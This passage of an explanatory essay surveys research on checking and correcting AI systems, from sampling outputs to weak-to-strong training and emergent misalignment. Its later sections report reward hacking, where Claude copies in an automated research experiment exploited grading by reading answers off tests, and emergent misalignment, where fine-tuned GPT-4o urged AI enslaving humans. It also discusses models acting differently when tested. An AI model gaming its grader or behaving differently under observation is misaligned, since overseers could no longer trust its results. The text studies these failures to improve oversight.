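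When most outputs share an error, the first assumption fails and highlighting marks the correct outputs instead of the wrong ones. Suppose the system had dropped the year from nearly every date. The few letters that still had a year would be highlighted as outliers, and a supervisor who trusted the highlighting might remove the year from those too.

Something like this happened with IRIS, a web-page editor that Gupta, Chugh and colleagues (2019) present in *User-Interactive Machine Learning Model for Identifying Structural Relationships of Code Features*. IRIS learns patterns from the page the user is editing, such as "a figure contains a caption", and lists them as if-then rules. Clicking a rule highlights matches in green, near matches in yellow and violations in red. *Editable AI* (Chugh, Solis and LaToza, 2020) gives more details of the IRIS user study. The 24 participants averaged about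 three years of web development experience. Each did two of three tasks, using either IRIS or the same editor without the list of rules.

One task was to find and fix inconsistencies in a page. People with IRIS scored 23.5 out of 27 points and took 29.4 minutes, while people without it scored 14.8 and took 44.1 minutes. Everyone with IRIS used its highlighting, but a few "fixed" code that was already correct, because some faults were so common on the page that IRIS had listed them as patterns. A user can reject such a pattern, and IRIS then removes the matching examples from its training data so that it won't learn similar patterns again, but the user first has to realize that the pattern is wrong.

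A supervisor, rather than an algorithm, can also choose which kinds of case to look at. *AnchorViz* (Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues, 2019) lets users place markers for concepts on a map of documents, and each marker pulls similar documents toward it. In one scenario, a food blogger training a program to recognize recipe pages places a marker for restaurant menus. He sees that the program labels some nearby pages as recipes and discovers that they advertise catering, a category he hadn't thought of.

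In a study by Suh and colleagues, sixteen people each spent about 20 minutes looking for errors in a classifier for cooking pages. The researchers were most interested in errors caused by a missing feature, as when a date program has no feature for the sender's office. All but one participant found such errors at a higher rate than any of the automatic sampling methods. Among the pages where the classifier was least confident, 47.8% were errors but only 8.7% were errors of this kind, compared with 24.0% of all pages. Reviewing a system's least confident outputs is therefore a poor way to find concepts it has no features for. However, retraining on randomly chosen pages gave overall accuracy at least as high as retraining on the pages chosen by 13 of the 16 people. This comparison was a little unfair to the participants, because the retraining did not add features for the concepts they had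 discovered.

### Summarizing everything the system does

A system that picks its own questions has the same blind spot, because it asks about cases it finds uncertain, and the mistakes it makes with confidence never come up. It also explains its reasoning on each case it asks about, so the supervisor judges it entirely from those cases and can come away with too good an impression. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) call this "narrative bias" in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*.

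Popordanoska and colleagues give an example with 941 blue points and 100 red ones, with the red points in 25 small clusters. After 140 questions, a standard method was still asking about the clusters it already knew and had missed most of the others. They propose summarizing the system's behavior on all inputs as a short list of if-then rules. The supervisor looks for a wrong rule and supplies a counterexample. In their tests there were usually 5 to 30 rules to read, compared with hundreds or thousands of cases. On the colored points, the F1 score averaged 0.70 with the summaries and 0.52 to 0.55 with two methods that ask questions. On ordinary datasets the differences were mostly small, and the summaries sometimes did worse.

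The supervisor in these tests was a simulation that picked the worst rule about 90% of the time. A human supervisor would have to recognize that rule. Someone who has forgotten the British office might see nothing wrong with "Read all dates month first", but the mistake in "if the office is British and the first number is 12 or less, read the month first" would be hard to miss.

A summary can also be wrong about the system. Let $h$ be the system, $h^*$ the rule the supervisor intends, and $g$ and $g^*$ the summaries of each. If no summary differs from what it summarizes on more than a fraction $\rho$ of inputs, then the system's error rate $L$ satisfies

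$$L(h,h^*)\le L(g,g^*)+2\rho$$

Even when the supervisor has made the summary perfect, so that $L(g,g^*)=0$, the system can still be wrong on up to $2\rho$ of its outputs, because the summary can miss rare errors. Once the letter system reads the day first for numbers above 12, the summary "each date follows its office's order" is false, yet it matches the system's behavior on 97% of the letters. A supervisor who relied on it would miss all 289 false dates. Popordanoska and colleagues' summaries generally had an F1 score above 0.8 for reproducing the system's answers, and a summary with that score could easily miss an error of this size.

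People can check the individual associations a system has learned. In *When and Why does a Model Fail?* (2021), Liu, Guo and Mahmud extracted the 2,000 words with the most influence on a program that classifies short texts as positive, negative or neutral. Paid assessors judged within an hour whether the program was right to associate each word with a positive or negative label. They found 161 wrong associations, including "panera", a restaurant chain the program treated as positive. The researchers then calculated how much of the support for each new prediction came from these 161 words. The share was 93% for "Panera gives me diarrhea", which the program labeled positive, and 50% for "Panera is good", where the word "good" also supported the prediction.

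On a standard test set, 67.7% of the predictions flagged by the loosest threshold were wrong, as were 85.9% of those flagged by the strictest. The program was only 46% accurate, so about 54% of randomly flagged predictions would also have been wrong. The approach is attractive for oversight because someone who marks a word as misleading helps to check every future text that contains it.

### How many letters to read

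Random sampling requires no theory of where the errors are. If a fraction $q$ of the letters contain a false date and the reader recognizes a false date with probability $r$, the number of letters that gives a 95% chance of catching at least one is

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-qr)}$$

The table applies this to the 289 false dates, treating each draw as independent.

| Letters sampled from | Reader recognizes every false date | Reader recognizes half |
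|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 103 | 206 |
| The 800 British letters | 7 | 16 |

At a minute each, checking 103 letters takes less than two hours, which is reasonable for a rule that changes 10,000. But the reader needs the originals to compare with the finished letters, however large the sample is.

Checking seven British letters is as likely to reveal false dates as checking 103 random ones, but the supervisor has to know to look at British letters. A supervisor who doesn't know that can check seven letters from each office. With 15 offices, that is 105 letters, about the same work as the random sample, and it is much better at catching errors in a small office's letters. If one office had sent only 50 letters, 18 of them with false dates, a random sample of 103 would have about a 17% chance of including any of those 18, while seven letters from that office would very probably include one.

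Finding nothing is harder to interpret. If $n$ random letters contain no recognizable error, the 95% upper limit on the true error rate is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If the supervisor finds no false dates in a sample of 300 letters, the error rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%, or 100 false dates. If the supervisor recognizes only half of the false dates, the rate could be as high as 2%. To lower the limit to ten false dates, the supervisor would have to read about 3,000 letters and find none, which would take 50 hours. Sampling is therefore good at detecting common errors, but showing that rare ones are absent takes much more reading. These estimates hold only for a fresh sample, not for letters the supervisor has already used to adjust the rule.

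### Tests inside and outside the scope

When somebody can foresee a rare error, testing for it takes much less work than sampling outputs to find it. The supervisor could make two copies of a letter dated "7/9/2026", one from an American office and one from the British office, and require the two dates to come out differently. The month-first rule would fail this test. The near-scope prompts in *RLVF* served a similar purpose for written feedback.

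*Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) automates tests of this kind for programs that classify text. The tool makes altered copies of labeled examples and specifies how the program's answer should change, if at all. For instance, extra spaces should not change the answer, while an inserted "not" may have to reverse it. The tool reruns the same pairs of originals and copies on every new version of the program, and compares two versions only on pairs whose original both versions classify correctly. It can block a release if the share of pairs that pass falls too far.

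In one case, retraining raised accuracy on the original examples from 46% to 73%, while the share of extra-space pairs that passed fell from 69% to 45%. Checking accuracy alone would have missed this decline. Across three updates and several datasets, the tool flagged 16 such declines in 81 comparisons, 11 serious enough to block a release. Hossain and colleagues tested small classifiers of an older type, so the numbers may not carry over to current language models, but the method doesn't depend on the type of model.

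Tests can also miss an error completely. In the programming course, a wrong repair passed because every test sequence began with 1. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) studies repairs that pass but change far more than they should. The researchers planted one or two small faults in each of 400 short Python functions and asked language models to fix them. Because they had planted the faults, they knew the smallest repair, which never touched more than two lines. In one case, changing a single line was enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4's repair also passed them, but it deleted five lines and added 60.

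They measure the excess by comparing the faulty program $C$ with the model's repair $M$ and with the smallest repair $G$:

$$E=d(M,C)-d(G,C)$$

Here $d$ is the number of code symbols that must change to turn one program into the other, as a fraction of the longer program. The average excess was 0.195. When Zhu and colleagues asked the models to keep as much of the original code as possible, it fell to 0.131, and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. Some current models, such as Claude Opus 4.7, made small repairs either way, while the excess for GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting fell from 0.299 to 0.159.

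Among 530 repairs that passed their tests but changed far more code than needed, 34.7% altered the function's outputs or side effects, according to labels from a language model. A reviewer with a list of changes would at least have seen that a one-line fault had led to a rewrite. The size of a change is only a warning sign, though. An annotator examined 100 large repairs and judged about 18% of those with a clear verdict to be legitimate alternatives. The planted faults were also simpler than most real ones, and real repairs sometimes need to be large.

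Zhu and colleagues then tried to train a small model, Qwen3 4B, to make minimal repairs. They tested it on the kinds of fault used in training, new kinds of fault, and general programming problems, where the original model scored 32.6%.

| Training method | Familiar faults repaired | New kinds of fault repaired | General programming score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the smallest repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | 17.7% |
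| Imitating its own smallest successful repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 25.7% |
| Preferring small repairs to large ones | 75.2% | 78.7% | 28.0% |
| Reward for small repairs that work | 80.2% | 78.2% | 33.2% |

Imitating the smallest repairs did best by a wide margin on familiar faults, but the other two columns show that it taught the model to undo particular faults and cut its general programming score by nearly half. The equivalent check for a correction to a language model would be to test outputs like the corrected one, other outputs within the correction's scope, and unrelated outputs.

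### Comparing a language model before and after

A language model with new weights could answer any prompt differently, so a better average score doesn't rule out new errors. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) study "negative flips", questions that an old version answers correctly and its replacement gets wrong. They compared five pairs of successive open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, an older Qwen model chose the blue whale, the expected answer, and a newer one chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, each old version solved between 43 and 125, and its replacement failed 10 to 17 of those.

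Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that would predict these failures. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. For harder mathematics and code, adding a measure of how much the two versions' probabilities differed helped more often. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining them rarely beat the best single one. These updates were complete new releases, which change much more than one correction does. Still, the result suggests that no single signal will reliably predict failures, so a supervisor should save the old version's answers and compare them directly with the new version's.

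With thousands of answers to compare, another language model can do the first reading. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, describe a procedure that needs only the two models' outputs:

1. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from real users.
2. A language model describes how each pair of answers differs.
3. The program groups similar descriptions and condenses each group into one claim, such as "the new version uses more tables".
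4. A language model tests each claim on 500 further prompts, recording how often the difference appears and how often the claim names the right model.

The procedure revealed changes between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that Google had not documented. Tables appeared in 13.9% of the preview version's answers, up from 0.7% in the other version, and a direct count confirmed the increase. The procedure also detected harmful advice from a model that researchers had trained to give risky financial advice. This difference appeared on only 3.4% of the test prompts, but each time the procedure correctly identified the trained model as the one giving the harmful advice.

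The method failed on a model that researchers had trained to assume its user was female. Few of the prompts could have brought out this assumption, and it never appeared in the model's answers. Kempf and colleagues note that their scores apply only to differences the method has found, so a good score is not evidence that nothing else changed.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look below the surface of the answers. For each possible next word or word fragment $v$ after a text $x$, a model calculates a score, $\ell^v(x)$. They run the model before and after training on ordinary web text and compute

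$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{after}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{before}}(x)$$

They then list the words whose scores are most often among those that rise the most. For example, a model trained on documents about baking cakes may give "cake" a higher score even in text about something else. A word can appear on the list even when the increase is too small to affect what the model writes. On models with planted biases, the method found words related to more than a third of the biases without anyone guessing what to look for. The method requires access to the scores, which companies don't always provide.

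These methods would probably show what a narrow correction is about before they showed which cases it affects. Either might reveal that a corrected model now writes out the names of months. The comparison would need prompts containing one office's letters to show that the model writes the wrong month for that office. Both methods also depend on a model behaving the same way in a comparison as in ordinary use, which is doubtful for models that detect signs of a test.

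### Keeping, narrowing or undoing the correction

When a check finds an error, the supervisor can narrow the correction instead of undoing it. The month-first rule improves 9,200 letters but puts false dates in 289. Undoing the rule would remove the false dates but lose the improvements. Limiting it to American offices keeps all 9,200 improvements and returns the 800 British letters to their original form, which their readers understood. The supervisor can then correct a British letter and check that result separately.

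Sheng and Lu tried something similar with model updates, sending the questions most likely to go wrong back to the old version and letting the new one answer the rest. They offer this only as a proof of concept, and it requires a usable warning signal for the task. With letters, the office is known, so the supervisor can specify exactly which ones go to the old version. Both approaches require someone to have kept the old version.

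A fixed threshold for undoing a correction can let damage accumulate. In Hossain and colleagues' tool, each version that passes becomes the baseline for the next. If the threshold is a drop of five points, five corrections that each lower the score by four points will all pass, even though together they lower it by 20. The supervisor can guard against this by also comparing every new version with the original, uncorrected one.

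## Correcting work that the supervisor cannot fully judge

Every check on the letters relies on someone who can recognize a false date when shown the original figures. The researchers who tested such checks usually knew the right answers too, and some had planted the errors themselves. A supervisor who reviews legal advice or a large program often cannot be sure what the right answer is, and may approve a wrong output or "correct" a right one without ever finding out.

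Suppose the letters also tell customers whether the company owes them a refund. The supervisor isn't a lawyer and rejects every late claim, unaware that the law gives some customers more time. The supervisor reviews 20 letters and gets two decisions wrong for this reason. The rule "follow the law" matches 18 of the supervisor's decisions, while "decide as the supervisor would" matches all 20.

A learner that allows for mistakes does not solve this. Allowing for mistakes works when they are random, but the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern that the system can learn. If the learner assumes that any decision has a 10% chance of being a slip, the legal rule produces these 20 decisions with probability $0.9^{18}\times0.1^2\approx0.0015$. The rule that copies the supervisor produces them with certainty, so the evidence favors it by a factor of about 670. After 40 decisions with four errors,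 the factor is about 440,000. A strong prior for the legal rule might outweigh the evidence from 20 decisions, but each further batch from the same supervisor makes that less likely.

Testing on a held-out set doesn't help if the same supervisor labeled it, because a system that copies the supervisor's mistakes will get a perfect score.

The supervisor could ask another language model to judge. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested this on answers that users had complained about in real conversations. Two models each revised the answers with and without seeing the complaint, and a stronger model judged which revision was better. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, the judge preferred it 34% of the time for one revising model and 54% for the other. These figures are rough because an automated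 check decided which revisions had worked, and it agreed poorly with a human annotator on real conversations. The check was much more reliable on faults that the researchers had planted, and there the judge preferred the fixed answer in 55% and 81% of cases. The complaints evidently contained information that the judge lacked, so a supervisor who defers to such a judge may discard good corrections.

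### Trusting the stronger model

One response is to accept that the labels are imperfect and hope that the model learns what the supervisor was trying to convey. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this hope at OpenAI by letting a small model stand in for the human supervisor:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, with all its mistakes.
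2. They fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and a copy of the student trained on correct answers 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that only matched its supervisor would score 0.

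When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, the PGR on language tasks was typically about 50%. It rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues added a training term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. The student could do this because it already knew a great deal about the tasks from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and the labels were needed only to bring out that knowledge.

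Burns and colleagues got much worse results when predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the closest of their tasks to ordinary feedback. They also give two reasons their setup may be too easy. The student had seen plenty of human-level work in pretraining, but there is no written superhuman work for a future model to learn from. Future models will also know human behavior very well, which may make it easier for them to imitate a human supervisor's errors than it was for GPT-4 to imitate a small model's.

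The confidence term favors the model's own answer. Supervisors make corrections when they disagree with that answer, so the term will tend to discount corrections, including the right ones. This helps on balance if the model is usually right when it and the supervisor disagree. In the British letters example, though, the model has confidently learned to read the month first, so the term would preserve the error.

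Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain which of a supervisor's errors a student copies. Their proofs cover simple students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. In the clearest case, the supervisor's error has a part $e_{\text{in}}$ that the student is able to represent and a part $e_{\text{out}}$ that it isn't. If $A$ is the error the student would make even with perfect labels, then on average

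$$\text{supervisor's error}=\lVert e_{\text{in}}\rVert^2+\lVert e_{\text{out}}\rVert^2,\qquad \text{student's error}=A+\lVert e_{\text{in}}\rVert^2$$

The student copies $e_{\text{in}}$ in full and filters out $e_{\text{out}}$. Suppose $A$ is 2 and the supervisor's total error is 5. If $e_{\text{in}}$ accounts for 1 of the 5, the student's error is 3, which is lower than the supervisor's. If $e_{\text{in}}$ accounts for 4, the student's error is 6, which is higher. Two equally accurate supervisors can therefore have very different effects on the same student. Any capable model could represent a simple pattern like "Late claim, no refund".

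Li and Cai also prove that, in general, one cannot tell which supervisor is better for a student from outputs without correct labels. They construct two situations in which the learner observes the same things, but the best way to weight two supervisors is reversed. A limited number of reliable labels can settle the choice, and that number does not grow with the size of the student's internal representation. So it may be worth paying a lawyer to check a few dozen refund decisions even if checking all 10,000 would be too expensive.

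More labels from the same supervisor have limited value. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that, in their setting, the student improves at first and then stops at a limit set by the supervisor's bias. They also tested hundreds of language-model versions saved during pretraining and found that the ability to outdo a weak supervisor appears fairly abruptly.

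The latest large test, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), produced a far higher score. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent five days looking for better ways to train a student with 4 billion parameters under a supervisor with half a billion. The student's task was to predict which of two chat answers was better. Claude reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers who had spent seven days tuning earlier methods. Claude's best method also scored 0.94 on checking mathematics, but only 0.47 on checking code. Its second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the results on code worse.

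Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the experiment, that Claude could submit predictions as often as it liked and get back a score based on the correct answers. A supervisor who can't judge the work would not have had those scores. On the mathematics task, one copy of Claude noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to pick that, which made no use of the supervisor. The researchers disqualified this entry. The good results on mathematics show that the 0.97 didn't come just from overfitting to one test, but someone with the correct answers still had to confirm that the method worked.

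One of the methods Claude found estimates when to overrule the supervisor by combining the student's prediction with an estimate of how reliable the supervisor is on examples of that kind. Suppose the student gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor chose B. If supervisors are right 70% of the time on such examples, the odds of A to B are $0.8\times0.3$ to $0.2\times0.7$, so A is still more likely to be better, at 63%. If they are right 90% of the time, A falls to 31% and the supervisor's choice stands. The method then trains the student on these revised labels and repeats the estimate.

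This method had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, but on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production data, it improved the result by only half a point, which could easily be chance. Wen and colleagues think their way of asking the model for its preferences gave too weak a signal to correct the labels. Anthropic's summary describes the method tested on Sonnet 4 as the most effective one, which doesn't match Wen and colleagues' account.

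*Trust Functions* (2026) describes a simpler approach, which uses the weak model's internal activity to predict which labels are probably right and trains the student only on those. The same kind of data isn't available for a human supervisor, so a similar filter for people would have to use something else, such as their stated confidence or whether two of them agree. All of these experiments trained the student on whole datasets of labels. They show that a model can avoid copying a supervisor's errors when it has many examples to compare, but a supervisor who makes three corrections doesn't provide that many.

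### Making the extrapolation readable

Instead of trusting the model to extrapolate well, people could decide how it should extrapolate. This is the aim of imitative generalization, which Beth Barnes describes in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, a post based on work with Paul Christiano at OpenAI. The system searches for a hypothesis $z$, written so that people can use it, and two human judgments determine how good it is. One is how plausible $z$ is before anyone looks at the data. The other is how well people would predict the known labels if they took $z$ to be true. With $D$ the set of labeled examples, the best hypothesis is

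$$z^*=\arg\max_z\Big[\log P_H(z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P_H(y\mid x,z)\Big]$$

where $P_H$ stands for a person's probability. This is Bayes' rule with a human prior. Nobody could make all these judgments by hand, so models learn to imitate them. People then use $z^*$ to label a sample of the new cases, and another model learns from that sample to label the rest. This last model handles only cases like those in its training, so the risky step from old cases to new ones goes through a hypothesis that people have read.

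In Barnes's example, people who don't know dog breeds have to recognize huskies. All the huskies in the labeled photographs are on snow, but some in the new photographs are on grass. A neural network may well learn that a photograph with a white lower half shows a husky. People would find that description absurd and prefer one that mentions a large, fluffy dog resembling a wolf.

The objective doesn't guarantee that the sensible description scores best. Snow is easier to recognize than a wolf-like dog, so people might predict the labels slightly better with the absurd rule than with the sensible one.

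| Hypothesis $z$ | Plausibility | Probability given to each right label | Score after 50 photos | Score after 100 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 1 in 100 | 0.90 | −9.9 | −15.1 |
| A husky is any dog in a photo with a white lower half | 1 in 100,000 | 0.99 | −12.0 | −12.5 |

The description with the higher score is chosen. After 50 photographs that is the sensible description, but by the 73rd the other one scores higher. If both predicted the labels equally well, the sensible description would keep the higher score however many photographs there were. The human prior determines the choice between rules that fit about equally well, as they usually do after a few corrections, but a large dataset can outweigh it.

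It also has to be a good prior, and a supervisor who has forgotten about the British office does not have a good prior for dates. $z$ does have an advantage over the explanations that language models give of their own answers, which may not match how the models reached them. People make predictions using $z$ itself, so a hypothesis that sounds good but predicts badly is not chosen.

The most serious objection is that $z$ may be too large to read. In programming by demonstration, programs were often short enough for users to look through, but a description of everything an image model has learned about dogs would be enormous. It also isn't clear that words could convey what a model has learned about how proteins fold. Searching through long texts for the best one is also hard, because the usual methods for training networks don't apply directly to text.

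Barnes suggests that other AI systems could help people find the parts of a long $z$ that matter. $z$ could also be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". Even a blind person could then label photographs by checking which detectors had responded. But the notes have to be true. A snow detector mislabeled "husky detector" would predict the training labels just as well, and people would have to notice that ears and fur had no influence on it. Barnes calls imitative generalization more a research proposal than an algorithm. For small tasks such as the letters, though, a version of it is already practical, since a supervisor can read four candidate rules and judge which makes sense for an office in London.

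### Breaking the judgment into smaller decisions

A person who can't judge a whole piece of work may still be able to answer questions about parts of it. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, apply this to people who want a website but don't know how to specify one. Their system asks its questions before any code exists:

1. It turns a short request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform", into a tree of topics, from the main functions to business rules and design.
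2. For each topic, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know".
3. It summarizes the answers as a preference and adds this to the preferences so far.
4. It revises the remaining topics in light of those preferences, so one answer can change many later questions.
5. When no topics remain, it writes a detailed requirements document for the website.

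The test used 37 cases based on real websites. For each site, a language model wrote a requirements document, and another model played a non-expert user who wanted exactly what the document described. The score is the share of those requirements that a third model judged the system's own document to meet.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Scalable Interactive Oversight |
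|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The 54% improvement in the paper's abstract comes from comparing the last two figures for Gemini. Compared with the coding tool that asked no questions, the improvement was 19% for Gemini and under 4% for Claude. Ordinary conversation did worse than asking no questions for two of the three models, which is a little surprising.

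Most of the benefit seems to have come from propagation, which means revising the later topics after each answer. For the website's main functions, asking questions that were easy to answer raised GPT-5's score from 0.576 to 0.623, and adding propagation raised it to between 0.740 and 0.764.

Only one real non-expert used the system, on ten cases. The documents improved as this person answered more questions, but the test included no comparison with another method. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.5 build websites from the documents and judge the results. Its scores rose from 0.338 without questions to 0.656 with them. Human judges scored only the sites that worked, and their scores rose much less, from 0.453 to 0.520. The human scores are the better guide to what a supervisor would notice, and they suggest a modest gain.

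Zhou, Xi and colleagues then trained a smaller model to ask better questions, using only the user's reactions. The model lost reward whenever the user answered "don't care". Its average score rose from 0.527 to 0.536, but fell on two of the three parts of the document left out of training. Adding an expert's assessment to the reward raised the average to 0.559. Outside judgment was still useful because users are sometimes happy to answer questions that don't matter.

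The researchers also warn that accumulated preferences may amplify an early misunderstanding until the system settles on the wrong goal. Their system asks again from a different angle when a user seems unsure, but this helps only if the user knows they are unsure. In the refund example, the system could ask the supervisor when each claim arrived and whether the customer was in hospital, and a clerk can answer both. But the hospital question will come up only if someone knows that a hospital stay matters.

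### When a narrow lesson changes the whole model

Overgeneralized feedback can make a model give code-only answers to the wrong questions, and fine-tuning on a narrow task can even make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an unmentioned security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of similar requests, but it also said that AI should enslave humans and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. Betley and colleagues call this spread to unrelated questions emergent misalignment. On eight chosen questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned (harmful or hostile to people),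 compared with none before the training. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

The training data fitted at least two hypotheses: "write insecure code" and something like "be an assistant who harms people". In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues tested this by training another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it and said it was for a computer security class. That copy showed no similar misalignment, so the apparent intention behind the answers mattered as well as the answers themselves.

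This result suggests a countermeasure called inoculation prompting. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, and later uses the model without that instruction. The model is then less likely to learn the behavior as part of its general character, because the instruction already accounts for it. Explaining a correction could help in a similar way. If a supervisor deletes a safety warning from a letter because the customer has already received it, a model trained only on the deletion might learn to hide risks. No experiment here tested a single edit like that, but the insecure-code results make it sensible to record the reason for a harmless correction that looks harmful.

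Six thousand examples are far more than a few corrections, but *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* reports a broad effect from a single example, using a different technique. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a program adds to a model's internal activity while the model runs. The experimenters adjusted one until a 14-billion-parameter coding model would complete a web server with a particular piece of malicious code. They added a second vector that made the model less likely to refuse, and asked the model what it would do as ruler of the world. Across four such vectors, the string "surveil" appeared in 2 to 27 of 100 answers, and it appeared in none without them.

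The result shows that models can have a general tendency toward harmful behavior that a single example is enough to locate. It doesn't mean that one bad correction will corrupt a fine-tuned model. A commenter on the post points out that fine-tuning needed varied data to produce the effect, probably because a fine-tuned model can memorize a few examples but a steering vector can't. The malicious code was also more blatant than in the original experiment.

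A few bad corrections among many good ones also seem unlikely to do this kind of damage. Betley and colleagues cite work in which the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and later training on a smaller number of harmless examples reduced it. In their own experiments, stopping training early was not a simple fix. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing a fifth of the harmful examples lowered the rate of misaligned answers by five points or raised it by ten, depending on which fifth was removed. The same paper cites a comparison of several countermeasures used during training, none of which fully kept the narrow behavior while preventing the broad one.

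The effect is also less stable than the first reports suggested. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes large drops in misalignment when researchers changed only the format of the training data, for example from requests for advice to coding tasks. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the responses. When the researchers made the lengths comparable, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. Someone who corrects a model and sees it recover immediately should therefore check whether it has only learned to write shorter answers.

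*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment in most cases rose as a fine-tuned model fitted its narrow training data better, so success on the corrected task doesn't show that the model behaves well elsewhere. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that a low overall rate of misaligned answers can hide a large change in one kind of behavior. A supervisor would therefore need separate results for each kind of behavior, as with each office's letters.

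### Learning to please the grader

In the refund example, the law conflicted with the supervisor's opinion of it. Reinforcement learning can push a model toward a similar choice. If the grader and the users want different things, the answer that suits the grader gets a higher reward. Barnes describes a related worry that a model trained only on questions people can answer may learn to answer as people would, even when it could give a better answer.

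A model exploited its grading in a similar way during Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment. On a task that involved predicting whether code was right, one copy of Claude ran the code against some tests and read off the answers. This could raise its score without any progress on learning from a weak supervisor. Claude's assignment was to raise the score, though, so the episode doesn't show that training, let alone a few corrections, gives a model a general habit of pleasing its grader. A model has little room for such tricks when its supervisor can judge the work, because the best way to satisfy the supervisor is to get it right. If the supervisor can't judge the work, an answer that only looks right earns the same approval as a correct one.

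If a habit of working out what the grader wants did arise, varied training might strengthen it, because it would be useful on every task. If 1,000 rounds of training are split evenly across 10 tasks, a skill that helps with only one task gets 100 rounds of practice. With 100 tasks, that skill gets only 10 rounds, while the habit still gets all 1,000.

Correcting a system on varied examples helped in Huang and colleagues' robot experiments. Variety can eliminate a rule that works only by coincidence on a few tasks, but not one that earns the grader's approval on all of them. Eliminating that kind of rule requires cases where the grader's approval and the right answer differ, and someone has to know the right answer to find them. Comparing a model's behavior before and after a correction may not reveal such a rule either, because a model that picks up signs of a test may give whatever answers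 the tester seems to want.
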